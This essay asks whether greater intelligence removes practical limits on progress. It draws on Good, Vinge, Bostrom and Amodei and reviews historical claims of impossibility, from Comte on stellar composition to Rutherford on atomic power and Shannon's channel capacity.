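# Does greater intelligence remove all practical limits on progress?

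## What would it mean for intelligence to remove a limit?

People cannot yet cure most cancers, halt ageing or travel to another star. Writers on the long-term future disagree about how many of these problems a much more intelligent mind could solve. Some expect such a mind, whether a machine or an enhanced human, to overcome nearly every obstacle. Others expect it to overcome only those that people would have overcome anyway with enough patient work. Still others attribute most of the delay to things that intelligence can hardly change, such as the years a clinical trial takes.

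A practical limit is any obstacle that stops people from achieving something at a given time, whatever its cause. An ultimate limit follows from the laws of physics or from mathematics, and so applies to every possible agent. In 1900 nobody could fly across the Atlantic or send a signal faster than light. Both were practical limits, but physicists did not yet know that the second was also an ultimate limit.

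### Where the question came from

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the question its modern form in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined that engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", educated it, taught it how it was built and asked it to design a better one. Science would then advance far faster than it ever had, and medicine would make "giant strides every month". Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. An editor of the volume added in brackets that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks weak, but the objection does not depend on it.

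In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) made the argument that most later writers quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to control it. The argument is about how intelligence might grow, which is a separate question from how much a mind can do once it has grown. Good expected that designing the first machine, at least, would take experiment as well as theory.

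The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge widened the claim from machines to progress in general. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) pointed out that animals adapt to most problems no faster than natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind that ran such trials even faster would outpace humans by a similar margin, and that developments people expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive within a century. He called this break in history the Singularity because existing models of the future would fail there.

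In November 1996 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the mechanism on an internet mailing list. Hanson worried that becoming smarter might get harder faster than the minds attempting it got smarter. Yudkowsky (1996) answered with arithmetic. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI researchers who run on those computers take over the work. The first doubling takes them two years, the next takes one because they now think twice as fast, the one after takes half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four, computing power would become infinite within four years, which would be enough for any task, however steeply its difficulty rose. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power does not equal smartness. The argument also depends on a large assumption, that every stage of making a chip, including the factory work, speeds up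 along with the thinking.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expressed a related idea in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with the equation d*W*/d*t* = *cNV*, where *W* is the world's knowledge, *N* is the resources that people devote to computing, *V* is the speed of computation and *c* is a constant. Kurzweil assumed that *V* is proportional to *W* and that *N* grows exponentially. Knowledge then grows double exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The equation has no term for experiments that take a fixed amount of time, or for problems that get harder as the easy ones run out.

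In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom found it "hard to think of any problem" that a superior mind could not solve, "or at least help us solve". Bostrom listed the end of ageing and disease, self-reproducing space probes and the copying of human minds into computers among its likely products. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was more guarded. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and rejected both the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days and the opposite view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

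### Intelligence, knowledge, effort and power

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing intelligence with knowledge, effort and power. A padlock with four dials, and so 10,000 possible codes, shows how they differ. Someone who has the code uses knowledge to open the lock in seconds. Someone without it can use effort and try every combination, which takes at most about five and a half hours at two seconds a try. If the lock is poorly made, a more observant person can pull on the shackle, feel each dial catch slightly at its correct digit, and set the dials one at a time in no more than forty tries. This person had the same lock and dexterity and didn't know the code either, so the difference is intelligence. Someone with bolt cutters, or with the authority to make the owner open the lock, has power.

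Intelligence here means the ability to find good solutions with a given set of information and resources. Sustained effort means continuing to spend labour, time and equipment and to run experiments while intelligence stays roughly the same.

Speed of thought is hard to classify as either effort or intelligence. *What is the Singularity?* (2010), an unsigned essay, makes the usual comparison between a neuron, which fires at most about 200 times a second, and computer chips of the time, which ran at about two billion cycles a second. A mind that thought a million times faster than a human would experience a year of thought in 31 seconds. It could do far more work before a deadline, but it might not have any ideas that a human couldn't reach with enough time. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds of better quality, using a dog to illustrate the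 difference: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" This section therefore treats speed alone as more effort in fewer hours, and counts only a better mind as more intelligent.

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all fields. Bostrom, who used a similar definition, excluded companies and the scientific community. These groups achieve things that no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they do worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. The exclusion is useful because the achievements of science as a whole over decades are the best example of sustained effort.

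Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues that "smarter than humans" isn't a meaningful comparison because intelligence has many dimensions. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that intelligence has many dimensions but reject Kelly's conclusion. They write that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans still far outdo chimpanzees. That reply seems sufficient here, because one mind can be better than another on every dimension relevant to a problem, and comparing them then doesn't require combining the dimensions into a single score.

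It is less certain that greater intelligence brings greater power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that small advantages in science and planning have often let one group of people dominate another, citing the Spanish conquistadors. But the conquistadors also had steel, horses and smallpox, so the example does not isolate the effect of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that gains in intelligence may not always turn directly into gains in power, because capabilities can run into bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a necessary input whose scarcity limits the result, however plentiful the other inputs are. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gets little from hiring more pilots.

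### Five kinds of limit

Which inputs can run short? Amodei offers a list of what holds intelligence back, and a slightly different division suits the wider question better.

Intelligence acts most directly on limits that come from missing knowledge. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but Amodei notes that another 25 years passed before anyone realised it could be used as a general tool for editing genes. On his account, the discovery could have come years earlier if somebody had made the connection.

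Resources and equipment can also be scarce. Particle accelerators supply too little data for physicists to choose among their many theories. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Some processes take time no matter how much anyone thinks about them. Cells need time to divide, animal experiments can run for months, and studies of long-term effects in humans can run for decades. Amodei thinks powerful AI might double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but adds that nobody might know by then, because the people whose lives it extended would not have lived long enough to show it.

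Human institutions and consent are a fourth kind of limit. Laws govern clinical trials, governments move slowly, and people decline to change their habits. Amodei blames regulation and misplaced fear for much of the lost benefit of nuclear power and supersonic flight. But some of these limits exist on purpose. A patient's right to refuse an experimental drug slows research, and few people would call removing that right progress.

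The last group is the ultimate limits, such as the fact that no signal travels faster than light, or that the square root of two cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Amodei also includes the number of transistors that fit on a square centimetre of chip before the chip becomes unreliable. This example is doubtful because the number depends on how engineers build the chip, and it shows how easily an engineering limit can be mistaken for a law of nature.

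Unpredictability does not fit neatly under any one of these headings, because some of it comes from missing knowledge and some of it is an ultimate limit. Amodei treats it as a separate kind of limit. He gives the example of three bodies moving under each other's gravity, whose paths even an extremely powerful AI could forecast only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, trace such failures partly to imprecise measurement, which better instruments can reduce, and partly to quantum uncertainty, which no instrument can reduce.

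Real problems usually combine several kinds of limits. A new cancer drug needs an idea, a laboratory, months of animal testing, volunteers and a regulator's approval, and a brilliant idea reduces only some of these requirements.

### Removing a limit, going round it and getting there sooner

Vaccination removed a limit by eradicating smallpox, which no longer shortens anyone's life. In animal research, Amodei hopes that intelligence might produce a way to learn from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals. That would go around a limit rather than remove it, because animals would grow no faster and anyone who still needed a live one would face the same delay. A third possibility is choosing experiments better, so that a team needs three rounds of animal tests instead of ten. Each round would take as long as before, but the team would reach its answer sooner.

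The difference between removing a limit and working around it matters most for ultimate limits. Nobody can remove the limit set by the speed of light, but engineers who want a faster computer can put its parts closer together. An absolute limit can therefore still leave people able to do most of what they wanted. Amodei expects that, in general, scarce inputs will hold intelligence back heavily at first, and that over time it "routes around" them without removing them. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, one reader of his essay asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks cannot be sped up or circumvented. The question is reasonable, but being unable to rule out a workaround does not mean that anyone has found one.

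### Three claims of different strength

With these terms in place, the idea that intelligence overcomes limits divides into three claims.

1. The strong claim: enough intelligence removes every practical limit.
2. The middle claim: enough intelligence removes every limit that sustained effort would remove.
3. The weak claim: greater intelligence only brings the same results sooner.

If the padlock had forty dials, a machine trying a billion codes a second would need more than 10²³ years to try them all, while a person who could feel the dials catch would need at most 400 tries. If less intelligent people would never have noticed the catch, however long they worked at it, then intelligence has opened a lock that effort alone would not, and the weak claim is false. If someone would have noticed it eventually, intelligence has only saved time. But if the dials gave no clue, the clever person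 would have to try codes like everyone else, and the strong claim would fail unless there were some way around the lock.

Taken literally, the strong claim would be refuted by a single ultimate limit, so any serious version has to exempt such limits. Critics also describe the claim more often than anyone defends it. Davis (2015), in *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, reads Bostrom as predicting an almost omnipotent machine, but Bostrom's 2003 wording includes problems that it could only help us solve. Kelly attributes to people who expect superintelligence the belief that it can solve *most* of our problems. Heninger and Johnson test the idea in its most generous form. They grant a mind unlimited memory and computing power, require only that it obey physics, and look for tasks at which it would still do badly. Any limit they find applies to every lesser mind too. They also note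 that a superintelligence has nothing to add at noughts and crosses, which humans already play almost perfectly.

According to the middle claim, intelligence can substitute for effort, a belief Kelly calls "thinkism". The hard cases for this claim are those where the effort consists of waiting. For example, we can find out what a drug does to people after thirty years by waiting thirty years. For the middle claim to be true, a good enough mind would have to be able to find this out, or make the question unnecessary, without waiting that long.

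The comparison between chimpanzees and humans counts against the weak claim. Chimpanzees could never have built a rocket and landed it on the Moon, however long they tried, yet the biological difference between the two species looks small. *What is the Singularity?* gives it as a brain three times larger and at most twelve million bytes of genetic information. (The second figure comes from three billion base pairs, of which 1.6 per cent differ, at two bits each.) So a modest gain in intelligence can bring results that no effort at the lower level would have reached. It is much less clear whether another such gap lies above humans. Unlike chimpanzees, humans write down what they learn and build on it for centuries, and a species that can do this may eventually achieve anything that is possible. Bostrom (2009) proposed something similar for technology in *The Future of Humanity*. Under his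 technological completion conjecture, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless development efforts effectively cease. If the conjecture is true, greater intelligence can change when those capabilities arrive, and perhaps in what order, but it cannot add to them.

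## What became of limits once thought permanent?

Scientists and economists have often called something impossible and explained why. Their record is the closest thing to a test of whether practical limits last. Their reasons matter as much as the outcomes, because the reasons show whether a better thinker could have spotted the mistake at the time or someone had to run an experiment first.

### The composition of the stars

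In *Cours de philosophie positive*, the French philosopher Auguste Comte (1835) set limits on what astronomers could ever know. He argued that people can perceive the heavenly bodies only by sight, so they can never answer questions about them that looking cannot settle. Astronomers could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars, he wrote, but could never study their chemical composition. He thought their true average temperatures would also remain unknown forever. Comte also considered greater intelligence, writing that a blind species could have no astronomy, however intelligent we imagined it to be.

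He admitted that it would be rash to say exactly where the limits of knowledge lie, and he expected astronomers to measure the distances of some stars before long. Friedrich Bessel published the first such measurement three years later.

The evidence against Comte's main claim was already in print. About twenty years earlier, Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight and seen lines in starlight as well, but nobody knew what they meant. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen explained the lines by showing that a hot gas gives off light at wavelengths peculiar to its elements, and a cooler gas absorbs light at the same wavelengths. By comparing the dark lines with the colours of flames in a laboratory, they could identify elements in the Sun, and within five years astronomers had done the same for bright stars. In 1868 observers found a line in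 sunlight that matched no known element. It came from helium, which chemists did not find on Earth until 1895.

Comte's stated premise was almost right, since spectroscopy is a kind of visual observation, according to astronomy notes from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. His mistake was to assume that light could reveal only geometry and motion. A better reasoner who knew of Fraunhofer's lines might have suspended judgement, which was Comte's own rule for doubtful cases. But no one in 1835 could have deduced which lines belonged to iron, so somebody still had to burn the elements and look. The remark about a blind species has not held up either. Since 2015, detectors have picked up gravitational waves from colliding black holes, which give off no light.

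### Britain's coal

British coal consumption was growing by about 3.5 per cent a year when the economist William Stanley Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865. He calculated that at that rate, annual consumption would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million in 1961. Total consumption over 110 years would be about 100 billion tons, more than the 83 billion that a geologist had estimated lay within 4,000 feet of the surface.

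Jevons concluded that such growth could not last, though he did not expect the mines to run empty. He thought it would noticeably slow within a century, and that Britain would then lose its industrial lead because fuel would be too expensive. He saw no adequate substitute for coal. He wrote that a single ironworks would need 1,000 large windmills, and that replacing coal with timber would take forests two and a half times the area of the United Kingdom. He considered petroleum only the "Essence of Coal", and scarcer, and called importing coal "a commercial impossibility and absurdity". In the chapter that discusses windmills, he also ruled out commercial air travel for ever because the wind made it too uncertain.

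The check on growth in British coal output came on time. Growth fell from about 3.6 per cent a year in the 1850s to 2.2 per cent in the 1890s, and output peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data. Britain has imported more coal than it mines since 2001. In 2025 it mined 120,000 tonnes, according to the UK government's digest of energy statistics, *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026).

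The British economy nevertheless kept growing, on other fuels. Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* attributes the fall in coal output mainly to causes other than geology, and finds that Jevons missed both later gains in efficiency and the large-scale arrival of petroleum. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes called the argument "over-strained and exaggerated", as quoted in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). That seems a fair description of the gloomier passages, but Jevons was asking about Britain's lead over its rivals, and Britain did lose that lead. He also allowed that people might some day collect the power of sunbeams. His mistake was to treat coal as irreplaceable. Drillers, engine builders and shipowners developed the alternative over decades, with no single idea responsible, so this case shows the importance of sustained effort more clearly than the others.

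### Flight

*Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), by the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, reprints an essay on flying machines that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight eight weeks later.

Newcomb's main argument was the square-cube law. Doubling every dimension of a machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so a larger machine is less able to lift its own weight. A machine the size of a watch might carry a button, but one big enough to carry a man might never leave the ground. He also asked how the pilot could land, since only speed held the machine up, and pointed out that an engine failure would kill everyone on board. He thought his proof was as complete as any proof about the physical world could be, but it covered only known substances, machinery and forces. He thought people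 might fly if they had a material a hundred times as strong as steel or a way to reverse gravity.

The square-cube law is true and still constrains aircraft designers, but lift grows with wing area multiplied by the square of the speed. A machine doubled in every dimension has twice as much weight on each square metre of wing, so it needs to fly only √2 times as fast, or about 41 per cent faster. Newcomb had explained that a flat plate carries more weight the faster it moves. He also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's reply that a builder could escape the law by changing the design as the machine grew. Otto Lilienthal had landed safely after nearly all of the roughly 2,000 glides he made in Germany in the 1890s.

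The Wrights achieved powered flight with wood, cloth and wire, and needed no new substance or force. They flew gliders for three seasons, tested some 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, learned to steer by twisting the wings, and built a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower. Their longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and by October 1905 a later machine had flown 24 miles. Their success came from long work and good judgement about what to test, and was an exception to Newcomb's claim that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover "some agency of which they have had no conception".

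### Atomic energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". Newspapers printed several versions of the remark. *Nuclear Fission*, by the historians Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), quotes a version in which he was speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge. Edge's essay on failed forecasts, *Predicting the Future*, has him adding that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy commercially, but gives no source for the wording.

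He had good reasons. The year before, two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them from an accelerator. Each hit released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton needs one million electronvolts, the experimenter uses 100 trillion to release 17 million, or about six million times the yield. This calculation still holds, and nobody has made a power source out of an accelerator. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) compares the method to making antimatter at the CERN laboratory and burning it as fuel.

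Nuclear power came from the neutron, which one of Rutherford's colleagues had discovered in 1932. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. In the autumn of 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard was walking in London, thinking about Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine", when he saw how a chain reaction might work. If a neutron made a nucleus release two more neutrons, each of those could do the same, and the number would double at every step. About eighty doublings would be enough to split every atom in a kilogram of the right material. Lev Landau described the same condition in 1934. In 1936, Rutherford said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if slow ones could be produced with little energy.

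Nobody yet knew of a nucleus that behaved this way. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element roughly half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the nucleus had split, and calculated that each split released about 200 million electronvolts. A team in Chicago ran the first chain reaction four years later.

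Better reasoning might have saved some of that time, because the existing data could have revealed fission up to four years earlier. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934, and by 1938 radiochemists had tried to identify as many as sixteen radioactive products, ten of which they took for elements heavier than uranium. The experiments had been splitting uranium atoms without anyone noticing. Badash and colleagues add that physicists already knew the masses of nuclei well enough to see that splitting a heavy one would release energy, yet hardly anyone discussed it. The chemist Ida Noddack did suggest in 1934 that uranium might be breaking into large pieces, but nobody followed it up. Physicists settled a separate question, whether each fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, by measurement in 1939.

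Experts never all agreed about atomic energy. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that practical use looked more remote the more physicists learned, but the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky had called it inevitable in 1922. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators, thought in 1933 that it was "purely a matter of marksmanship", so he kept hoping for a method that never worked. Rutherford's real view is also in some doubt. Backreaction reports the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a new weapon. Around 1930 he did quietly tell a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country. But he had also told a friend in private that he slept soundly, since if atoms could be made to disintegrate in that way, it would have happened long ago on so old a planet.

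### Nerve and imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), sorted such mistakes into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the critic has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons correctly from the known facts, but a vital fact is undiscovered and the critic will not admit that it might exist.

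Newcomb was Clarke's leading example of failed nerve, but the spaceflight examples are clearer. In 1926 a Professor Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine supplies fewer than 1,500, and concluded that reaching the Moon was impossible. But the fuel does not have to escape. A rocket burns it near the ground and leaves it behind, so many kilograms of fuel can supply the energy to lift one kilogram of cargo. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a round trip to the Moon would take a million tons at launch for every pound of cargo. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton per pound. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he assumed an inefficient path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would use most of its fuel fighting gravity.

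Under failures of imagination, in *The Failure of Imagination*, the chapter that follows, Clarke put Comte and Rutherford.

Greater intelligence would help with one kind of failure far more than the other. Anyone who thought clearly about Bickerton's sum could have corrected it in an afternoon, but no one could have reasoned from the facts known in 1835 to the spectrum of iron. Clarke's own examples do not always fit. Rutherford admitted that an unknown process might change things, and Newcomb wrote that only "a bold prophet" would set any limit to possible discoveries. Clarke also says that scientists around 1900 were almost unanimous that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, but Newcomb's essay opens with a trial by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who was building a flying machine.

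A larger problem is that Clarke has no category for people who correctly said that something was impossible. His first law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". He derived it from a collection of errors.

### Refuting a limit and evading it

The Wrights refuted Newcomb's claim by doing what he said nobody could do, under the conditions he had named. The builders of nuclear reactors only evaded Rutherford's claim, because they released the energy by a different process and left his calculation about accelerators as true as before. Unlike a refuted claim, which contained an error, an evaded claim may have been sound, and it still applies to anyone who keeps to its conditions.

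The microscope gives the best example of evasion. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe showed that a lens cannot separate two points closer together than about

*d* = *λ* / (2 NA)

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Light behaves as a wave, so each point turns into a blur of roughly that width, and the blurs of close neighbours merge. For green light and a very good lens, *d* is about 200 nanometres. Most viruses are smaller than that, and so are nearly all the working parts of a cell.

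The formula itself suggests one way out, which is a shorter wavelength. Builders of electron microscopes took it in the 1930s, but their instruments need a vacuum and so cannot show living cells. Stefan Hell found a way to keep ordinary light. Biologists often attach fluorescent molecules to the thing they want to see, and in 1994 Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed lighting those molecules with one beam while a second, ring-shaped beam switched off all of them except the few at its centre. The blur is as wide as ever, but the observer knows that the light came from the small dark centre of the ring. If the second beam has intensity *I*, and *I*ₛ is the intensity at which it begins to work well, the resolution improves to about

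*d* = *λ* / (2 NA √(1 + *I*/*I*ₛ))

so that a beam 100 times as strong as *I*ₛ gives a picture about ten times as sharp. In 2006 Eric Betzig and others used a different trick. They switched on a few scattered molecules at a time, so that no two blurs overlapped, and located the centre of each one. With *N* particles of light from a molecule, the error in its position shrinks by a factor of √*N*, so 400 particles make it twenty times smaller than the blur. The microscope repeats this thousands of times and adds up the positions. Abbe had assumed that neighbouring points shine at the same time, and these methods drop that condition. They cost time and strong light, and they work only on things that can carry a suitable label.

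Solar cells followed a similar course. A cell absorbs only those particles of light that carry more than a certain energy, its band gap, and wastes any excess as heat. A low band gap therefore wastes energy from blue light, while a high one lets red light pass through unused. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of a cell with one band gap, now put at about 33.7 per cent for ordinary sunlight. No such cell has beaten it. Engineers exceeded that figure by stacking several materials, so that the top layer absorbs the blue light and lower layers absorb the rest. By 2022 stacked cells had reached 39.5 per cent in ordinary sunlight and over 47 per cent in sunlight concentrated by lenses. Stacking also has a limit, because even an infinite number of layers could convert at most about 68 per cent of ordinary sunlight, or about 87 per cent at the highest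 possible concentration.

### Limits that have held

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, or attempts to square the circle, double the cube or trisect an angle. It had no proof that any of these was impossible. Proofs that the three geometry problems cannot be solved with only a ruler and compasses came in 1837 and 1882, and physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s. The Academy was right about all four, although judged by Clarke's first law it would very probably have been wrong. Newcomb wondered whether flying was impossible too, like the three geometry problems, but flight proved possible.

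The rule against perpetual motion survived at least one serious challenge. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings, apparently without consuming anything. Newcomb wrote that a few specks of it "embody perpetual motion itself, almost". Three years earlier an American chemist had asked whether it would make lamps that burned for ever. Radium was in fact drawing on energy stored inside its atoms, which runs down as they decay. Physicists had found a new source of energy that still obeyed the rule that energy has to come from somewhere.

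Sadi Carnot's limit on engines dates from 1824. An engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*ₕ and gives off waste heat at temperature *T*꜀ can turn at most a fraction

1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ

of the heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If a better engine existed, it could drive a Carnot engine in reverse and pump all the heat back to where it came from, with work left over for nothing. Carnot thought that heat was a fluid, which is false, but his conclusion survived because the argument hardly depends on what heat is. For steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 20 °C the limit is about 66 per cent, and good steam power stations reach about 45. Engineers can raise the limit by burning fuel at a higher temperature. They can also avoid it with a fuel cell, which turns chemical energy into electricity without making heat first, though the wider laws of thermodynamics apply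 to fuel cells too.

Albert Einstein's theory of 1905 ruled out sending a signal faster than light, and no one has done it. In 2011 a team of physicists reported that neutrinos had covered the 730 kilometres from Switzerland to central Italy about 60 billionths of a second faster than light would have, but the result was an error caused mainly by a loose cable.

Claude Shannon's limit of 1948 is less famous but has had the closest approach. For a channel of bandwidth *B*, with signal power *S* and noise power *N*, he proved that the highest rate at which anyone can send information with as few errors as they like is

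*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

bits per second. A telephone line that carries a band of 3,000 hertz, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, can therefore carry about 30,000 bits per second. Shannon proved that codes good enough to approach this rate exist, but did not show how to build practical ones. Robert Gallager invented a suitable family of codes around 1960, and engineers mostly ignored them for three decades because the computers of the time could not handle the decoding. In 1993 a French group came close to the limit with a different design, and by 2001 researchers had designed one of Gallager's codes that, for very long messages, needs only about 0.1 per cent more power than the theoretical minimum. Nobody has gone past it. Home broadband reached millions of bits per second over the same copper wires by using frequencies far above those of speech, which increases *B*.

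These limits are more general than the ones that were overcome. Newcomb and Rutherford reasoned from the methods they knew, while Carnot's argument covers every possible heat engine and Shannon's covers every possible code. Abbe's limit and the solar cell limit are in between, because they apply to all designs that meet certain conditions, and people found useful designs that don't meet them. Whether generality also protects a limit from new physics is a separate question.

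| Stated limit | Premise | Outcome | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one can learn the composition of stars (Comte, 1835) | Only sight reaches the stars, and it reveals only geometry and motion | Refuted from 1859 | A new idea about known spectral lines, and laboratory work |
| British growth cannot outlast cheap coal (Jevons, 1865) | Coal is finite and nothing else can do its work | Coal output peaked in 1913, but the economy kept growing | Long work on other fuels, engines and trade |
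| No known means will give practical flight (Newcomb, 1903) | Weight grows faster than wing area | Refuted between 1903 and 1905 | Long work with known materials, and a wind tunnel |
| Splitting atoms will not supply power (Rutherford, 1933) | Almost every proton misses its target | Evaded in 1942 | The discovery of fission, and the idea of a chain reaction |
| Light microscopes cannot separate points closer than about 200 nanometres (Abbe, 1873) | Neighbouring points shine at the same time | Evaded from the 1990s | The idea of switching molecules on and off, with lasers and dyes |
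| A solar cell cannot pass about 34 per cent in ordinary sunlight (Shockley and Queisser, 1961) | The cell has one band gap | Evaded by stacking materials | Long work on making the layers |
| No machine runs for ever and does work without fuel | Energy is conserved | Holds | – |
| No heat engine beats 1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ (Carnot, 1824) | Nobody can get work from heat for nothing | Holds, though fuel cells avoid it | – |
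| No signal outruns light (Einstein, 1905) | The theory of relativity | Holds | – |
| No code beats a channel's capacity (Shannon, 1948) | A mathematical proof, for a given bandwidth and noise | Holds, and codes now come very close | New codes, and faster computers to decode them |

### Why lists of fallen limits mislead

A table like this cannot show how often claims of impossibility fail, because nobody chose the cases at random. Writers collect the claims that failed because they make good stories, and few people remember the engineer who said that a machine would not work and was right. Suppose scientists call 1,000 things impossible and are wrong about 30 of them. A book about those 30 would suggest that such claims always fail, when 97 per cent of them held. Retelling makes this worse because it easily drops qualifications such as Rutherford's "with the means at present at our disposal".

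The list of overturned limits is also biased, because it can only grow over time, even if scientists are almost always right. No number of failures can prove that something will never happen, since a single later success would refute the claim.

Some people who were wrong about limits still saw that past breakthroughs can be weak evidence about new ones. Newcomb warned that anyone who argues from past successes should look at the conditions that made them possible. In 1936 the astronomer Richard Woolley reviewed a book on rockets that reminded readers that flight had once been thought impossible, and he replied that the analogy was misleading. He was badly wrong about rockets, but the comparison was weak evidence, because the Wrights' success had no bearing on whether a rocket could carry enough fuel.

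Optimists have a poor record too. Future and Cosmos' *The Lesson From Arthur C. Clarke's Predictive Errors* (2014) reviews an article that Clarke published in 1999. He expected commercial power from cold fusion in 2002, a human clone in 2004, soil from Mars in 2005 and the closure of the last coal mine in 2006. None of these happened on time, and the blog found almost no successes up to 2014 apart from a probe that was already on its way to Saturn. Edge adds other failed predictions: the paperless office, space colonies, a flying car in every garage, the defeat of ageing, and human-level artificial intelligence, which people spent decades promising within ten years. In 1922 Francis Aston calculated that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. His physics was sound, but a century later no commercial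 power station runs on fusion.

Most of these forecasts gave a date, and missing it does not show that the predicted technology is impossible. The same blog counts the talking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* as one of Clarke's failed predictions, but computers now hold conversations with millions of people, some two decades after the date in the film. A count of missed dates does not distinguish technology that arrived late from technology that can never exist.

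Clarke wrote in 1962 that he did not know whether anyone had looked into why people said things couldn't be done. There still appears to be no systematic study that collects claims of impossibility from the time they were made and counts how many proved true. The closest work deals with forecasts in general. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel of judges found fewer than half had arrived in time, though in computing and communications the share was about 80 per cent. A similar study of impossibility would have to collect every such claim from a source, such as one journal over several decades, and follow up the obscure ones as well as the famous ones.

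## Would sustained effort overcome every obstacle that physics allows?

The record of past limits is too selective to show whether sustained effort always succeeds eventually, so some writers have argued the point from general principles. Nick Bostrom offers a conjecture about what people will achieve if they keep trying, while the physicist David Deutsch makes a claim about what anyone could achieve with the right knowledge.

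### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom conjectures that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". He uses "technology" to mean any useful information that people can pass on, so double-entry bookkeeping counts as well as tractors. A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Having a capability does not mean using it, so the conjecture could be true of a society that knew how to settle other planets but did not do so.

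Bostrom defines "possible" only in terms of physics and materials, which leaves open whether people can find and build everything that physics allows. If "possible" meant "what people will eventually achieve", the conjecture would be true by definition.

The conjecture would be false if some technology were too hard to develop however long people worked on it. Bostrom argues that a long task is not too hard in this sense if people can divide it into feasible steps, because the number of steps affects only when they finish. A system would be too hard if it were so complex, and so intolerant of errors, that nobody could build it by trial and error or by testing its parts separately. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued that software development has already met a complexity barrier. Bostrom finds such arguments problematic, and adds that barriers would have to block all of biotechnology,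 nanotechnology and artificial intelligence to keep humanity near its present condition. That is a good reply to anyone who expects progress in general to level off, but a single unreachable capability would still refute the conjecture.

The conjecture would also be false if people kept doing research but never developed some technology that they could have. Bostrom expects general progress to prevent this. Better instruments and understanding should eventually make a neglected technology possible to develop with very little effort, or open an indirect route to the same capability. Gallager's error-correcting codes fit this pattern, since it took three decades for computers to become fast enough to decode them.

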